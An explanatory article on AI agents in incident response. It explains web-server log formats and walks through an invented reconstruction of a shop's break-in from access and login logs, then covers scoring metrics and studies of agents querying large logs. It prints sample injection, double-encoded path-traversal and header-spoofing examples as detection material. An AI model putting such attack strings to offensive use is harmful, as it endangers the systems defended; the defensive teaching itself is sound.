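# AI agents in cyber defence: reconstructing attacks from server logs, hardening web servers, and scoring the work

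## The defender's job, the records a web server keeps, and what an agent is given

Incident response means detecting a break-in to a computer system, finding out what the attacker did, stopping the damage, repairing the system and checking that the repair holds. On a web server, much of the evidence is in logs, the files where the server software and operating system record their activity. Reading logs is slow, specialised work, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers built tests to measure how much of it an agent can do. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a command line or a database, reads the result and picks its next step. Attackers use agents too. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which used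 a new kind of weakness.

### From noticing to verifying

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and replaced a 2012 handbook. It defines an event as any observable occurrence on a computer or network, such as a login attempt. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or that breaks the law or a security policy. A single failed login is an event, but it takes analysis to tell whether five hundred of them amount to an incident.

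The guidance sorts security work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover ongoing preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident.

Noticing attacks is part of Detect. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations watch login attempts for guessed or stolen credentials, watch configurations for departures from a security baseline, and copy logs from many machines to a few log servers, where they can look for connections between the logs. They also recommend using software to filter suspicious events down to a set a person can examine, because there are usually far too many for people to read.

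Investigation and containment both belong to Respond. The investigator works out the sequence of events, the machines and accounts involved in each, and the root cause. The result is an attack chain, the sequence of an attacker's actions in one intrusion, each tied to evidence. The investigator also has to search machines that nobody yet suspects, because a superficial search can leave the attacker active elsewhere. Containment means keeping the incident from spreading, for example by moving an infected machine to an isolated network. It often has to begin before the attack chain is complete. A defender who delays containment to watch the attacker gathers more evidence, but the attacker may use the time to gain more access or reach other systems.

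Repair starts with eradication, which removes persistence mechanisms and closes the attacker's way in. Persistence mechanisms let the attacker keep access after a restart or a clean-up. Examples are an extra user account or a scheduled task that reopens a connection. The defender then restores service from clean backups, changes passwords, installs patches and tightens settings. The defender has to check the backups before using them, because they may date from after the attacker got in.

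Before the machine goes back online, the defender searches it once more for traces of the attacker, confirms that the root cause is gone and checks that the restoration is correct and complete. Monitoring continues afterwards.

When NIST published its handbook in 2012, most organisations finished response and recovery within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and the stages overlap but still depend on one another. If the investigation misses the page the attacker entered through, the repair will probably leave that page vulnerable, and a verification that tests only the listed repairs will pass.

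### One line of an access log

The access log is the web server's record of requests, normally one line each. Apache's *Log Files*, a page in the manual of a widely used web server, explains the most common layout. An invented line in that layout looks like this:

```
203.0.113.7 - - [14/Sep/2026:09:12:41 +0000] "GET /products?id=42 HTTP/1.1" 200 5120
```

| Part of the line | Meaning |
|---|---|
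| `203.0.113.7` | The network address of the client, the machine that sent the request |
| `-` | An identity supplied by the client's own machine; unreliable, and almost always a hyphen for "not available" |
| `-` | The user name, if the page requires a login through the web server itself |
| `[14/Sep/2026:09:12:41 +0000]` | The time at which the server received the request, with the time zone |
| `"GET /products?id=42 HTTP/1.1"` | The method (GET fetches a page), the address with its parameters, and the protocol version |
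| `200` | The status code: codes starting with 2 mean success, 3 a redirection, 4 a client error, 5 a server error |
| `5120` | The size of the response in bytes, without its headers |

The combined format adds the page the visitor claims to have come from and the browser's self-reported name. An attacker can put anything in either field. Apache also warns that clients can insert control characters into log files, so anyone who processes raw logs has to treat part of every line as untrusted input.

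Neither layout has a field for the body of a request. When a visitor submits a login form, the browser normally sends the name and password in the body, using the POST method, and the access log records only the form's address and the outcome. This protects passwords, but an attack inside a form field may leave only an ordinary-looking line in the access log.

### What the other logs add

The error log holds the server's diagnostic messages, each with a time, a severity level, the part of the software that produced it and, usually, the client's address. It also receives the error output of scripts, so a database error set off by a malformed request may appear only there. An administrator can have the server write the same identifier to both the access log and the error log, which lets an investigator match entries exactly instead of by time and address. Under the default settings of Apache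 2.4, the error log no longer records requests for files that do not exist, so a search for hidden pages shows up only as a run of 404 codes in the access log.

Login logs record attempts to sign in to the machine or to an application, with the account, source address and result of each attempt. Firewall logs record connections that the firewall allowed or refused. These can include connections from the server to unfamiliar addresses, which don't appear in an access log because it covers only incoming web requests.

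Operating-system audit logs are more detailed than access logs. They record the files each running program reads, writes or executes and the network connections it opens. If an access log shows that a request reached an upload page, an audit log can show that the web server then wrote a file and that the file started a command shell. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, built a test called AuditBench from such logs, using auditd on Linux and Process Monitor on Windows. The logs can be very large, though. One three-minute scenario in AuditBench has 1,782,760 raw lines, almost 10,000 a second.

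### Injection, brute force and path traversal

Injection is an attack that places commands or database queries inside input that the application then executes. It has its own category in the 2025 Top Ten of OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, as MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025* records. The invented line above requests product 42. If the application pastes that number straight into a database query, a visitor can send more than a number:

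```
"GET /products?id=42%20OR%201=1 HTTP/1.1" 200 318204
```

The code `%20` stands for a space. The database now looks for products whose number is 42 or for which 1 equals 1. The second condition is true of every product, so the database returns them all. The trace in the log is query language where a number belongs and a response about sixty times the usual size.

Brute force is repeated guessing of passwords or other secrets. One guess leaves a line like this:

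```
"POST /login HTTP/1.1" 401 312
```

Code 401 means that the server refused the request because it lacked valid credentials. A single line with this code could come from someone who mistyped a password, but several hundred from one address within a few minutes suggest that someone is guessing passwords. The most important line is the one that ends the series. If it has code 302, a redirection, the application may have accepted a guess and sent the visitor to the next page. An attacker can break up this pattern by spreading the guesses over many addresses, and it is then better to count failures per account in the login log.

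A path traversal request uses directory steps to reach files outside the folder the server should serve. As OWASP's *Path Traversal* explains, the usual means is the sequence `../`, which climbs one folder, though variants of it and absolute file paths can work as well:

```
"GET /download?file=../../notes.txt HTTP/1.1" 200 1840
```

A code of 403 or 404 would suggest that the attempt failed. The 200 suggests success but does not prove it, because some applications send their error pages with code 200. If the file on disk is also exactly 1,840 bytes long, the evidence of success is much stronger.

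### Settings, filters and catalogues

A configuration file controls how a web server behaves. It is a text file of instructions called directives. Some directives set which folders the server offers to visitors, and others control logging. In Apache, LogFormat sets the fields in each line of the log, and CustomLog sets the file the server writes those lines to. A weak configuration can therefore let an attacker in and also fail to log the intrusion.

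On many sites, a reverse proxy accepts requests from the internet and passes them to the web server. The server then sees the proxy's address on every request, so ten thousand visitors can look like one client in the log. Teradata's *Apache Log Configuration* reproduces a sample configuration file with a comment suggesting that administrators in this situation might log the X-Forwarded-For header, in which the proxy passes on the visitor's address. Visitors can also send this header themselves, so the logged address is reliable only if the proxy discards or corrects what they sent.

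The proxy is also a common place for a web application firewall (WAF), a filter that inspects web requests and blocks those that match its rules. A rule against `../` would block the download request above, but the flaw would remain in the application, which would still return the file to anyone who wrote the path in a form the rule missed.

Hardening a system means changing its settings so that attackers have fewer ways to attack it. Administrators usually check the server item by item against a baseline, which is a published list of secure settings. Examples include the Benchmarks from the Center for Internet Security (CIS) and the US Defense Department's Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs).

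The shared vocabulary for attacks is ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It groups attacker behaviour into tactics, which are goals, and techniques, which are types of action that serve those goals. Each has a number. Persistence, for example, is tactic TA0003, and brute force is technique T1110. The numbers make it possible to compare an agent's account of an intrusion with an answer key even when the wording differs.

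### Automation before language models

Researchers have been trying to automate the investigation for more than twenty years. Alert correlation, from 2002, used warnings from intrusion detectors and a list of prerequisites and consequences for each type of attack. For example, the software linked two alerts if the earlier one implied that the attacker had found a vulnerable service and the later one reported an attack that needed such a service. *SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) uses operating-system audit records instead. It builds a graph of programs, files and network connections, linked by the recorded operations between them. It marks data and code of unknown origin and raises an alarm when something marked serves a typical attacker's goal, such as changing the password file or sending out secrets. It then searches backward for the source and forward for everything the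 source affected. In one case this reduced 38.5 million events to a graph of 130. The system also reconstructed attacks on Windows, FreeBSD and Linux machines in a two-week exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its design assumes that the audit records have not been tampered with and that the machine was clean when monitoring began. Anand and colleagues note that such graphs take time and skill to interpret and do not include a written verdict. Language models can write one, and researchers used them to parse log lines and spot anomalies before giving them tools to investigate with.

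### What the harness supplies

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. It is necessary because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called the context window, and developers measure it in tokens, or fragments of words. If each line of the three-minute audit log took 30 tokens, the log would come to about 53 million tokens, and a window of one million would hold about a fiftieth of it. Web logs grow more slowly, but Apache estimates that they grow by a megabyte or more per 10,000 requests, so a site with a million requests a day would add at least 100 megabytes in that time.

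The harness in *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a test of attack-chain reconstruction, gives the agent a written brief, a searchable store of evidence and a fixed number of turns. Each piece of evidence is a card with an identifier, its source, the recorded observation and, where available, a time. On every turn the model reads the brief, the cards found so far, a compact memory and its own draft of the attack chain. It then chooses an action, such as a new search or a check on the order of two records, and may revise the draft. Every step in the draft must cite card identifiers. If the agent tries to submit a step with no support among the cards it has seen, the harness starts another search if any turns remain. At the end, the harness deletes citations to cards the agent never saw and drops any step left without evidence.

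In their survey of earlier work, Liu and colleagues observe that outcomes depend on how the harness frames actions, which tools it offers, and how much memory and budget it allows. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the same model may score higher or lower in a different harness.

### Counting right and wrong answers

To score an agent, an evaluator needs ground truth, the known correct answer. Suppose 40 of the 10,000 requests in a log belong to an attack, and an agent reports 50 requests as malicious. If 30 of those 50 belong to the attack, they are true positives, and the other 20 are false positives, or false alarms. The 10 attack requests that the agent missed are false negatives.

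Precision is the share of reported items that are right: 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of right items that the agent reported: 30 of 40, or 0.75. An agent can raise recall to 1 by reporting every line in the log, and can often raise precision by reporting only the most blatant request, so evaluators commonly combine the two in F1, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

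The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The agent that reports all 10,000 lines has perfect recall, a precision of 0.004 and an F1 of about 0.008.

Plain accuracy, the share of all requests that the agent sorts correctly, would be a poor substitute. The agent in the example sorts 99.7 per cent of requests correctly, but an agent that reports nothing would still reach 99.6 per cent. F1 has a limitation too, since it gives a false alarm and a miss the same weight. A false alarm may take an analyst ten minutes to dismiss, while one missed persistence mechanism can let the attacker back in after the repair.

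## How to reconstruct an attack from web-server logs

The traces of an attack usually lie in several logs, among thousands of ordinary requests. To turn them into an attack chain, a person or an agent has to:

1. collect the logs and the settings that control them
2. convert all times to one time zone
3. decode the requests
4. group them by client and session
5. mark the events that could belong to an attack
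6. separate attempts from successes
7. link entries in different logs that record the same event
8. put the events in order
9. map each step to an ATT&CK technique
10. state what remains unknown.

The steps overlap. In the example below, the investigator can only correct a clock error after linking two logs, and so has to go back from step 7 to step 2. An agent cannot read millions of log lines, so it has to search for the relevant ones, but it then treats them in the same way.

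### The incident

In this invented example, an online shop runs Apache on a single server. The lines below come from its access log for 14 September 2026, with the date, the two hyphens and the protocol version removed. The labels on the left are not part of the log.

```
A1   203.0.113.50   [09:02:11 +0000] "GET /backup.zip" 404 196
A2   203.0.113.50   [09:02:11 +0000] "GET /phpmyadmin/" 404 196
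A3   198.51.100.23  [09:02:40 +0000] "GET /robots.txt" 404 196
A4   198.51.100.23  [09:06:12 +0000] "GET /download?file=catalogue-2024.pdf" 200 733
A5   203.0.113.50   [09:08:30 +0000] "GET /download?file=..%2F..%2Fconf%2Fstaff.csv" 200 733
A6   203.0.113.50   [09:08:52 +0000] "GET /download?file=..%252F..%252Fconf%252Fstaff.csv" 200 412
A7   203.0.113.50   [09:15:20 +0000] "GET /products?id=42%27" 200 5120
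A8   203.0.113.50   [09:15:31 +0000] "GET /products?id=42%20OR%201=1" 200 5120
A9   203.0.113.50   [09:24:03 +0000] "POST /login" 401 312
A10  203.0.113.50   [09:24:07 +0000] "POST /login" 401 312
A11  203.0.113.50   [09:24:16 +0000] "POST /login" 302 -
A12  198.51.100.23  [09:31:04 +0000] "GET /products?id=42" 200 5120
A13  203.0.113.50   [09:31:02 +0000] "POST /staff/upload" 200 164
A14  203.0.113.50   [09:31:40 +0000] "GET /media/badge.php" 200 41
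```

The shop's application keeps a separate login log:

```
L1   2026-09-14 11:24:03  FAIL  user=tbrandt  ip=203.0.113.50
L2   2026-09-14 11:24:07  FAIL  user=mhale    ip=203.0.113.50
L3   2026-09-14 11:24:16  OK    user=mhale    ip=203.0.113.50
```

In the true attack chain, an attacker at 203.0.113.50 scans for pages, reads a file through path traversal, tries and fails to inject a database query, guesses passwords, logs in and uploads a script. The other address, 198.51.100.23, belongs to a harmless crawler, a program that fetches pages for a search engine. Real scanning or password guessing would usually leave hundreds of log lines, but this example is short enough to check by hand.

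### Collecting the logs and correcting the clocks

The investigator copies the logs from the server, and from a central log server if there is one, and works on the copies. Under NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, as quoted in Cloudaware's *Incident Analysis (RS.AN)*, investigators should preserve the integrity and provenance of incident data and record their own actions. They commonly protect integrity by computing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents.

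A server may also be set to log only some requests. *Configuring Logging*, from the manual for NGINX, another widely used web server, includes an example that leaves out requests with status codes starting with 2 or 3. On the shop's server, this setting would have kept only five of the fourteen access-log lines: three 404s and two 401s. It would have left out the requests for the stolen file, the successful login and the upload.

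Next, the investigator has to convert the times to one time zone. Each time in the access log ends with its offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which here is zero. The times in the login log have no offset. If the investigator sorts all seventeen lines by the printed time, the login entries come last, almost two hours after the upload. The attacker then seems to have uploaded a script without an account and broken into one later. The defender would look for an upload page that is open to anyone. They would also assume that the account `mhale` was safe until 11:24, and treat anything it did in the two hours before as the employee's own work.

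An investigator can correct the mistake by comparing the two logs. The access log has login requests at 09:24:03, 09:24:07 and 09:24:16, and the login log has entries from the same address at 11:24:03, 11:24:07 and 11:24:16. In both logs the gaps are four and nine seconds, and the results are two refusals followed by what looks like an acceptance. The login log is therefore probably two hours ahead of UTC, which would fit an application set to Central European Summer Time. Three pairs could match by chance, so the investigator should also check the application's time-zone setting and compare more logins from the same day.

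The two-hour correction would not work all year. The clocks go back on 25 October 2026, which would leave the application only one hour ahead of UTC. An entry stamped 02:30 that night could refer to either of two moments, because the hour repeats. The *Timestamp Audit Checklist* from SANS, a security training organisation, lists missing offsets, outdated daylight-saving rules and clock drift among the most common silent failures in investigations. A requirements guide for central log servers, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), describes the correct time of an event as critical to forensic analysis.

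The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, written in 2024 with agencies from eight other countries, recommends that all systems use UTC and write times in the form 2024-07-25T20:54:59.649Z, where Z stands for UTC. The UK Department for Education's *Logging application errors and information* asks for a similar format and the web request's identifier. If the shop had followed this advice and also written the identifier to its access log, the investigator could have matched the entries directly.

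Lines within one file can also be out of chronological order. By default, Apache logs the time it starts processing a request but writes the line near the end of processing. The upload began at 09:31:02 and took several seconds, so the crawler's quick request of 09:31:04 appears above it.

### Decoding the requests

In web addresses, a percent sign followed by two characters can stand for another character, such as `%2F` for a slash or `%27` for a single quotation mark. Decoding the first traversal request (A5) gives `../../conf/staff.csv`. The second request (A6) needs two rounds of decoding, because `%25` is the code for a percent sign. The first round turns `..%252F` into `..%2F`, and the second turns that into `../`. A search of the raw log for either `../` or `..%2F` would miss the second request.

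The double encoding also let the second request succeed. The shop's application decodes the file name once and rejects it if it contains `../`, but a later part of the program decodes the name again. The investigator should keep the original request beside the decoded one and decode it exactly as many times as the application does, since extra decoding can make harmless text look like an attack.

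Since version 2.0.46, Apache has added its own encoding to the request line, writing non-printable characters as `\x` and a two-digit code and putting a backslash before quotation marks. This makes raw logs safer to open, but decoding them can undo the protection. OWASP's *Implement Security Logging and Monitoring* therefore advises developers to make sure that untrusted data in a log entry cannot run as code in the program that displays it.

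### Grouping by client and marking suspicious events

Grouping by address attributes eleven access-log lines and three login entries to the attacker, and three access-log lines to the crawler. But an address does not identify a person, because everyone in an office may share one and an attacker can switch between many. A session identifier, which the application gives to each visitor, is often better, and the Australian Signals Directorate includes one in its list of details to log. Apache can log the cookie that contains it, but anyone who steals that cookie from the log may be able to take over the session. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* therefore advises against logging session tokens. The application can log a separate random number for each session instead.

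If the shop's server were behind a reverse proxy, all fourteen lines could carry the proxy's address, and grouping by client would fail. Apache has a module that restores the visitor's address from a header such as X-Forwarded-For, but its result depends on which machines the administrator has told it to trust. Suppose the proxy adds each visitor's address to the end of this header, and the attacker sends a request that already contains the crawler's address there. The server receives:

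```
X-Forwarded-For: 198.51.100.23, 203.0.113.50
```

As Apache explains, the module reads the list from right to left and stops at the first address that it does not trust to supply the preceding one. If the administrator has listed only the proxy as trusted, the module stops at 203.0.113.50, the attacker's address. If the administrator has set no trusted proxies, the module trusts every machine that supplies the header, and the server logs the crawler's address. NGINX's *Module ngx_http_realip_module* describes a similar function, which also keeps the original connection address in a variable. Logging both addresses lets an investigator check a suspicious one against the other.

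After decoding and grouping the requests, the investigator marks those that could belong to an attack. The attacker first requests a backup file and a database administration tool, neither of which the shop has or links to. Later requests contain directory traversal sequences and database query code. The attacker also tries to log in to two accounts within four seconds. The Australian Signals Directorate lists one address trying to log in as several users as an example of anomalous behaviour, but warns that everything on its list could be legitimate. Two colleagues in the same office could produce this pattern if they both mistyped their passwords at the same moment.

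The crawler is probably harmless, although it receives a 404 half a minute after the scan, for the same kind of missing file, and then uses the download page that the attacker exploits two minutes later. It requests `robots.txt`, which lists what crawlers may fetch and which well-behaved crawlers ask for first. The catalogue is an old file that other sites still link to, and the product request contains only a number. These facts are better evidence that the crawler is legitimate than its self-reported name.

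### Telling successes from attempts

Four of the attacker's requests contain an attack in the address. The server answered all four with code 200, but only one attack succeeded. Because the server can return code 200 with either a stolen file or an error page, the investigator compares the response sizes with those of harmless requests.

When the crawler requested the old catalogue, the application returned code 200 and a 733-byte notice that the file was unavailable. The first traversal request also returned 733 bytes, so it very probably got the same notice. The second returned 412 bytes, exactly the size of `staff.csv` on the server's disk. This is strong evidence that the second request retrieved the file, as long as nobody has changed the file since the attack. Repeating the request on an isolated copy of the server would strengthen the evidence.

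The crawler's request for product 42 returned 5,120 bytes, and so did both injection attempts, so the application apparently used the product number and ignored the injected text. Matching sizes do not rule out every kind of injection, because some injected commands reveal information by making the database delay its answer. Apache can log how long each request took, but its common log format leaves this out.

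Response sizes have other weaknesses. Apache normally logs the size of the response itself, but the client may have received less if the connection broke off. An optional field records the bytes actually sent. Compression can make the logged size differ from the size on disk, and a page that displays the date or a shopping basket can vary in size between visits.

The investigator needs both logs to judge whether the login succeeded. The 302 alone is not enough, because an application could also redirect a failed login back to the form. Once the times are corrected, the login log has an `OK` for `mhale` at the same second. Almost seven minutes later, the same address used the staff upload page, which sends anyone without a valid session back to the login form. Together, this evidence makes a successful login close to certain.

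Logs are not always this easy to match. NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* notes that different logs may have no values in common, because each records only what its designers considered most important. Application logs like the shop's are valuable because they contain details such as the account name. OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet* says they give much greater insight than server and network logs alone, but are often missing, disabled or badly configured.

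The upload's log line alone isn't enough to tell whether the upload succeeded, because the 164-byte response could be a confirmation or a message that the shop does not accept this type of file. But 38 seconds later the attacker requested `/media/badge.php` and received 41 bytes with code 200. The scan shows that this server returns a 404 for missing files, so the script was probably in place by then. The script is 2,310 bytes on disk, and the response would have been that size if the server had sent the file itself, so the server most likely ran the script and returned its output.

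A failure code does not prove that an attack failed. An injected command can take effect before the application crashes and returns a 500. Once attackers have their own script on the server, they can make it return any status code, including a 404.

### Order and cause

After the correction, the events form a single sequence from 09:02:11 to 09:31:40. The times give the order of the steps but don't establish that one caused the next. To establish a cause, the investigator has to ask whether the later step would have been possible, or would have looked the same, without the earlier one.

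The upload depended on the login, because the upload page rejects anyone without a session. A test on a copy of the server can confirm this. The link between the stolen file and the password guesses is weaker. The file, `staff.csv`, lists employees' account names, including both that the attacker tried. The attacker could also have found `tbrandt` on the shop's public contact page, but `mhale` appears nowhere on the site except in the file, so the file is its most likely source. Only timing connects the failed injection to the password guesses that followed.

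These differences affect the repair. If the attacker could have got the account names from somewhere else, fixing the download page would not have prevented the login. A limit on password guesses might not have prevented it either, because the attacker logged in as `mhale` on the second try.

Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction in the DiagChain test. Most links in their reference chains mean only that one record came after another, so their ordering measure tests whether an agent has the chronology right, not whether it has found the causes.

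### Dividing the chain into steps and naming the techniques

An investigator also has to decide how much activity counts as one step. In the part of DiagChain built from Linux logs, Liu and colleagues normally start a new step when the attacker turns to a new page, command, target or aim, and they merge repeated attempts on the same target. By this rule, the two traversal requests are one step, and so are the two injection attempts. The successful login uses the same page as the failed guesses, but it is a separate step here because it gave the attacker control of an account.

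| Step | Time (UTC) | Action and outcome | Evidence | ATT&CK technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02:11 | Scanned for pages and found none | A1, A2 | T1595.003, Wordlist Scanning |
| 2 | 09:08:30–09:08:52 | Read `staff.csv` through path traversal, on the second attempt | A5, A6 | T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| 3 | 09:15:20–09:15:31 | Tried to inject a database query and failed | A7, A8 | T1190, Exploit Public-Facing Application |
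| 4 | 09:24:03–09:24:07 | Guessed passwords for two accounts; both guesses failed | A9, A10, L1, L2 | T1110, Brute Force |
| 5 | 09:24:16 | Logged in as `mhale` | A11, L3 | T1078, Valid Accounts |
| 6 | 09:31:02–09:31:40 | Uploaded the script `badge.php` and called it once | A13, A14 | T1505.003, Web Shell |

Another investigator could reasonably count the call to `badge.php` as a seventh step, but the reference chain includes it in the upload step because it is the main evidence that the upload worked.

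Path traversal and injection against a public website both fall under technique T1190, so the number alone does not show that the attacker stole a file with one and got nothing from the other. An account of the attack therefore needs the outcome and the evidence beside each technique number. The Australian Signals Directorate does something similar in its case study of Volt Typhoon, a group that has attacked critical infrastructure, by attaching numbers to specific observed actions. For example, it assigns T1654 to the use of a Windows command to search logs for successful logins.

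The ATT&CK number should be no more precise than the evidence. ATT&CK divides brute force into subtypes, including guessing passwords for an account, trying one common password on many accounts, and trying passwords leaked from other sites. The shop's logs do not contain the passwords, so the investigator cannot tell which subtype the attacker used, and the table gives only the general technique. The logs alone also could not justify labelling `badge.php` a web shell, which is a script on a web server that lets an attacker run commands through web requests. But the investigator can open the file and see that it runs whatever command a request contains.

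### What remains unknown

Access logs omit request bodies by design. Apache has no optional field for them either, and the Home Office advises developers not to log full requests or file uploads because these can contain sensitive information. The log therefore does not include the name or contents of the file that the attacker uploaded, and investigators can only infer from the request that followed that it was `badge.php`. The file's creation time may support this inference, though an intruder can change it. Apache's optional field for the number of bytes received would also help to check the inference, because a 900-byte request could not have delivered a 2,310-byte script unless the attacker had compressed it.

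It is also unclear how the attacker got the right password so quickly. `staff.csv` contains names, accounts and job titles but no passwords. The password may have been easy to guess, or it may have leaked from another site where the employee used it. The employee may be able to help explain this, and should also confirm that the login at 09:24:16 was not their own.

The largest unknown is what the script did. The access log would look the same whether the script printed a greeting or copied the customer database to another machine. Operating-system audit logs and firewall logs could help settle this. Without them, the investigator can report that the script ran but should not conclude that the attacker took only `staff.csv`.

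The logs may also be incomplete because someone altered them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that some attackers change or delete logs on the machine they have broken into, and recommends storing copies in a separate, better-protected part of the network. On the shop's server, the attacker could run commands after 09:31, so the records from before then are more trustworthy than the later ones. Even the earlier records are safe only if they had already been copied to another machine by then. A long gap in the logs of a normally busy site, or a difference between the local and central copies, may point to tampering, but it can also have an innocent cause. For example, Apache can hold log entries in memory before writing them to disk, and a crash may then destroy them.

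Routine deletion causes similar problems. Administrators rotate logs, closing the current file at set intervals and starting a new one, and they usually delete old files after a while. Apache's examples rotate the log every 24 hours or at 100 megabytes, so an attack that runs past midnight may be split across two files. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that default retention periods are often too short, since an incident can take up to 18 months to discover.

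Suppose the shop keeps access logs for 30 days and login logs for a year, and notices the break-in on 1 November. Only the three login entries remain of the seventeen lines. They show two failed logins and a successful one, all from an unfamiliar address. A defender who fixed only the problems shown in these entries would change the password for `mhale` and leave `badge.php` on the server.

The investigator's conclusion should therefore state which period the logs cover. If the shop's surviving access logs begin on 1 September, the investigator can write that the first known attack request since then came at 09:02:11 on 14 September. Writing that the attack began at that moment would rule out an earlier visit, and the evidence of such a visit may already have been deleted.

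## Giving an agent access to logs too large to read

A model could read the shop's seventeen log lines at once, but an incident on a busy server can leave millions. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested pasting raw records from a malware infection into the context window until it was full. The infection had left 3,694 records, of which between 22 and 158 fitted, depending on the model, or 4.3 per cent at most. These were the earliest records, mostly of routine activity. All four models found the infected machine, but none found the fake download site or the three servers through which the attacker controlled the malware, because those appeared only in later records.

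Something therefore has to choose what the model reads, and each way of choosing can miss the decisive record.

### Reading in chunks

The most thorough method is to cut the log into chunks and have the model read them all. Anand and colleagues do this in AuditBench, where each chunk of consecutive lines fits, together with the instructions, into a window of 128,000 tokens. Because the model sees every line, nobody has to guess beforehand what the attack looks like. But the method takes many calls to the model. AuditBench's three-minute log, at roughly 53 million tokens, would fill more than 400 chunks. Cadet and colleagues estimate that their far smaller malware case would fill 24, so answering five questions would take 120 calls instead of five. Because one provider's limits required long pauses between calls, the analysis would take more than five hours instead of two minutes.

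Chunks also separate related events. In the shop's logs, about fifteen minutes pass between the theft of `staff.csv` and the login as `mhale`, and a busy site could record thousands of requests in that time. A model that read the login in a later chunk would see only that someone had entered the correct password after two failed attempts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), a study of language models in incident analysis, uses a running summary to keep such connections. The model summarises the first segment, then updates the summary with each later segment. But it writes the first summary before reading the rest of the log, so it may leave out details that turn out to matter. If the first summary omits the request for `staff.csv`, the model can't connect the login to that request.

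### Searching with queries and commands

An agent can also search for what it needs. If someone has loaded the logs into a database, the agent can write queries in SQL, the standard database language. *ExCyTIn-Bench*, a test of threat investigation, works this way, with 57 tables of logs from Microsoft's cloud and 7,542 questions about them. On the shop's server, a first query might count requests by client and status code:

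```
SELECT client, status, COUNT(*) FROM access_log GROUP BY client, status
```

The result has six rows, and it would grow with the number of clients, not the number of requests. One row shows that 203.0.113.50 made six requests that returned code 200. These include the file theft, both failed injections and the upload, so the agent needs a second query to tell them apart.

Errors in a table can make a query's results misleading. For example, if the timestamps in the login log are wrong and nobody has corrected them, a search for logins between 09:00 and 10:00 can return nothing, and the agent may wrongly conclude that nobody logged in during that hour.

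Shell commands need less preparation. The command `grep` prints every line of a text file that matches a pattern. It works on raw logs in any format, but it matches characters rather than meaning, so a search for `../` would miss the shop's encoded traversal requests. A search for `file=` on a busy site could return more lines than the model can read.

In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) combined the two methods on half an hour of logs from a web server during an attack that included password guessing. The model received an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and an overview of warnings from Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic. It could choose up to four ready-made queries, write one of its own, and search the login and system logs for keywords. Each query returned at most five rows.

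Four small models each did 100 runs per condition. Without the queries, none of the 400 runs recognised the attack, and most gave the verdict "uncertain". With them, the models recognised it in 81 to 100 per cent of runs. One clue was a series of 286 failed logins to a single account. On a harmless half hour from the same server, only 2 of 400 runs raised a false alarm, although GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time. These results are good evidence that queries supply information an overview leaves out. Because the test used a single attack and the models had instructions to look for repeated login failures, the results are weak evidence that a model can find an attack nobody has described to it.

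Giving a model too much freedom in writing queries can cause it to miss evidence. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool at a large internet company in which a model wrote its own queries to trace alerts back to the attacker's point of entry. The queries often matched so many irrelevant records that the model overlooked the important ones. In one case, an attacker had delivered a script disguised as a text document and then renamed it. The tool found the script but missed the command that renamed it, so it never traced the attack back to the download.

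SherAgent, the replacement, gives the model query templates to fill in with details such as names and times. If a query returns nothing, the model widens it in set steps, for example by dropping the file extension and then searching the parent folder. The harness also keeps a tree of findings, so the agent can return to an unexplored branch when another yields nothing. On 175 past cases, the share of correctly identified entry points rose from 61.1 to 92.2 per cent. An investigation cost less than $0.10 on average and took under four minutes. The system has since handled 53,849 live alerts. People checked 980 of them and found it right in more than 96 per cent.

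The templates also have a drawback. SherAgent decides whether it has finished by comparing its findings with five known types of entry, such as downloads and brute force, and might not recognise a sixth. It also starts from an alert. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) set agents a much harder task than finding one entry point from a known suspicious event. They gave the agents a database of raw Windows logs with no alert or hint, and asked for the exact time of each malicious event. They report that the best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found only 3.8 per cent of these events.

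### Retrieving prepared summaries

The system that Cadet and colleagues built does most of the selecting before the model starts. It uses a library of ready-made queries, each aimed at one kind of activity and linked to ATT&CK techniques. A query filters the records and condenses them, for example into a list of the accounts that logged in from each address. Software turns each result into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. When an analyst asks a question, the software embeds the question too and gives the model the seven results closest to it. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

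Condensing the records first matters because this kind of search works poorly on single log lines. The crawler's request for the shop's catalogue and the attacker's request for `staff.csv` have nearly the same wording, so their embeddings would probably be similar.

In the malware case, one summary listed security warnings about a machine, another listed the accounts that had logged in from its address, and a third listed the files it had downloaded. The model used the shared address to combine them and reported which user had downloaded the attacker's script.

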